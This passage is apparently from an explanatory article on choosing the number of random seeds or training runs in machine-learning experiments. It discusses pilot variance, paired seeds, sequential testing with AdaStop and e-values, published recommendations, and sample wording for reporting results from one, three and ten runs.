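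Knopov and Shvai tested how well a small pilot predicts the number of runs needed, using a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated the required number of runs from its variance, and then drew that many new ones. Two-thirds of the pilots gave too low a number. At the wider of two margins, the full experiment reached the right conclusion 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Replacing the pilot variance with its 80% upper confidence limit, which multiplies it by about 1.7 for a pilot of this size, raised that rate to 80%. It also raised the average total from 34 runs to 50, including the pilot. They suggest leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the number of runs depends on the data being tested.

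Public collections such as PolyPythias and the MultiBERTs can replace the pilot. But a standard deviation from one of them applies only to similar recipes and the same test, as the gap between MNLI and RTE shows.

Researchers can also train many small models alongside one large model per recipe. If large runs vary as much across seeds as small ones, the gap between two single large runs is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8, standard deviations. If the standard deviation is estimated from ten small runs, the threshold rises to 3.2 standard deviations, which is 14 points when the standard deviation is 4.4 points. Marosi and Antal similarly use more runs for smaller models, with three to five seeds per size for most models of up to 64 million parameters and one to three for models of 163 and 431 million.

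Sharing seeds between recipes can reduce the number of runs further. If scores from the same seed correlate at $r$ across the two recipes, the researcher needs about $16(1-r)/d^2$ pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. Knopov and Shvai found correlations from −0.51 to 0.80 in public collections. The correlations were negative in their two image-classifier comparisons, so a paired design would have needed more runs than an unpaired one, although ten pairs are too few to distinguish these correlations from zero.

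Using the same seed doesn't guarantee a useful pairing. If one recipe draws an extra random number, every later draw from the same generator will differ. Krishnamachari recommends generating the shared inputs once and giving each method its own generator for everything else. In training, this means using the same starting weights and batch order for every recipe, and a separate generator for each recipe's other random choices.

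### Adding runs until the answer is clear

A researcher who starts with five runs per recipe and gets an unclear result will want to train more. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that a test's false positive rate is no longer valid if she looks at the data early or collects more after an inconclusive result, unless the analysis corrects for it. If she tests at the 5% level after each of several equal batches, the rate rises to about 8% with two tests, 11% with three and 14% with five.

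This problem could affect *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, which reports a clear result from 15 seeds after an inconclusive one from five. But the p-values from 15 seeds were all below 0.002, so they would remain significant after correcting for testing twice.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure for adding runs in batches. In the paper's example, the researcher trains five runs per method and applies a test that reshuffles scores between the methods. If the result isn't clear, she adds five more runs to each method and repeats the test, up to a limit of 30 runs each. The procedure divides the permitted error among the tests to keep the overall false positive rate at the chosen level, even when she compares several methods. Five runs each were enough to distinguish two well-known learning algorithms on one simulated robot task, but 30 were not enough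 on another.

Mathieu and colleagues say the second pair performs equally, but their procedure doesn't test for equivalence, so the result is better described as undecided. They also state that, with few runs, their guarantee covers only whether the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The test could therefore detect a difference between two methods with equal averages because one is more erratic.

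A newer approach, based on e-values, lets the researcher stop after any run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a researcher wants to show that recipe A beats recipe B, and she trains both on one new seed at a time. She starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1.6 each time A scores higher and by 0.4 each time B does. If each recipe is equally likely to win, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that her money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop as soon as she has 20 units and claim a result at the 5% level.

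Seven straight wins are enough, because 1.6⁷ is 26.8. If A loses on the first seed, it then needs nine straight wins. A one-sided sign test with five seeds fixed in advance would need only five straight wins, so being able to stop at any time requires about two more seeds here. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that one version of this method is equivalent to Wald's much older sequential probability ratio test without the rule for accepting the null hypothesis.

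### Published advice

Recommendations for the number of runs differ widely. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* gave no number and suggested power analysis. A year later, *How Many Random Seeds?* worked through an example of that analysis. A pilot of five runs for each of two algorithms gave a gap of 1,382 points and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the calculation called for ten runs each. But it assumes a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13. It also treats the pilot gap as the true one, which is risky because a pilot gap can be large by chance. A better target is the smallest gap that would matter. The paper ultimately recommended using at least 20 runs in the pilot, then more than the calculation prescribes.

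In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that comparing median scores reliably would take 50 to 100 runs, which they considered impractical for most groups. They recommended keeping the usual three to ten runs, reporting bootstrap confidence intervals, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores. The interquartile mean gives much narrower intervals than the median, but with three runs the intervals still understated the uncertainty. It also ignores the worst quarter of scores, so it is unsuitable when rare failures are the main concern.

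| Source | Advice on the number of runs |
|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* | No fixed number; use power analysis |
| *How Many Random Seeds?* | Pilot of at least 20, then more than calculated |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 to 10 per task, with intervals and a robust average |
| Mathieu and colleagues | Start with 5 and add batches, up to 30 in their examples |
| Knopov and Shvai | Pilot of 4 to 6, then calculate; never fewer than 5 |
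| Reveron-Fonseca | About 10 pairs for a 10-point gap and 40 for a 5-point gap, in one task |

Much of the disagreement is about how large an effect researchers want to detect. Five runs per group are enough to detect a gap of 2 standard deviations, but a gap of 0.4 standard deviations takes 100. Krishnamachari's minimum of ten corresponds to a gap of 1.3. Reveron-Fonseca argues that no single rule such as "use ten seeds" can be right, because the main source of noise depends on the measurement. Average success varied mostly between seeds, while the yes-or-no verdict varied mostly between evaluations of the same agent.

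### Wording a result

A report should state the number of runs, what each seed changed, and which kinds of variation the interval covers. The invented sentences below do this for one, three and ten runs of a comparison between two training corpora.

For one run per corpus:

> "We trained one model on each corpus. The model trained on corpus A answered 71% of the 500 test questions correctly, and the other answered 66%. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, but that covers only the choice of questions, so we do not know whether the gap would persist with another seed."

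For three:

> "We trained three models on each corpus, using the same three seeds, which set the starting weights and data order. Models trained on corpus A scored higher on every seed, by 2.1, 4.0 and 5.9 points (mean 4.0, 95% interval −0.7 to 8.7). With three seeds, we cannot rule out that the corpora are equally good."

*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a physics study that trains every model with three seeds, similarly states that three seeds can show there is no large effect, but not that there is no effect at all. If two independent groups of three have equal averages, a t-test rules out only true differences larger than about 2.3 standard deviations. The study calls a difference significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three seeds per group, that threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, slightly less strict than the usual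 0.05.

For ten:

> "We trained ten models on each corpus, using the same ten seeds, and averaged the scores of the last seven checkpoints to get one score per run. We chose the number of seeds in advance. Models trained on corpus A scored 4.0 points higher on average (95% interval 1.5 to 6.5) and did better on nine of ten seeds. We tested only one model size. None of the 20 runs failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% if it is the same for both corpora."
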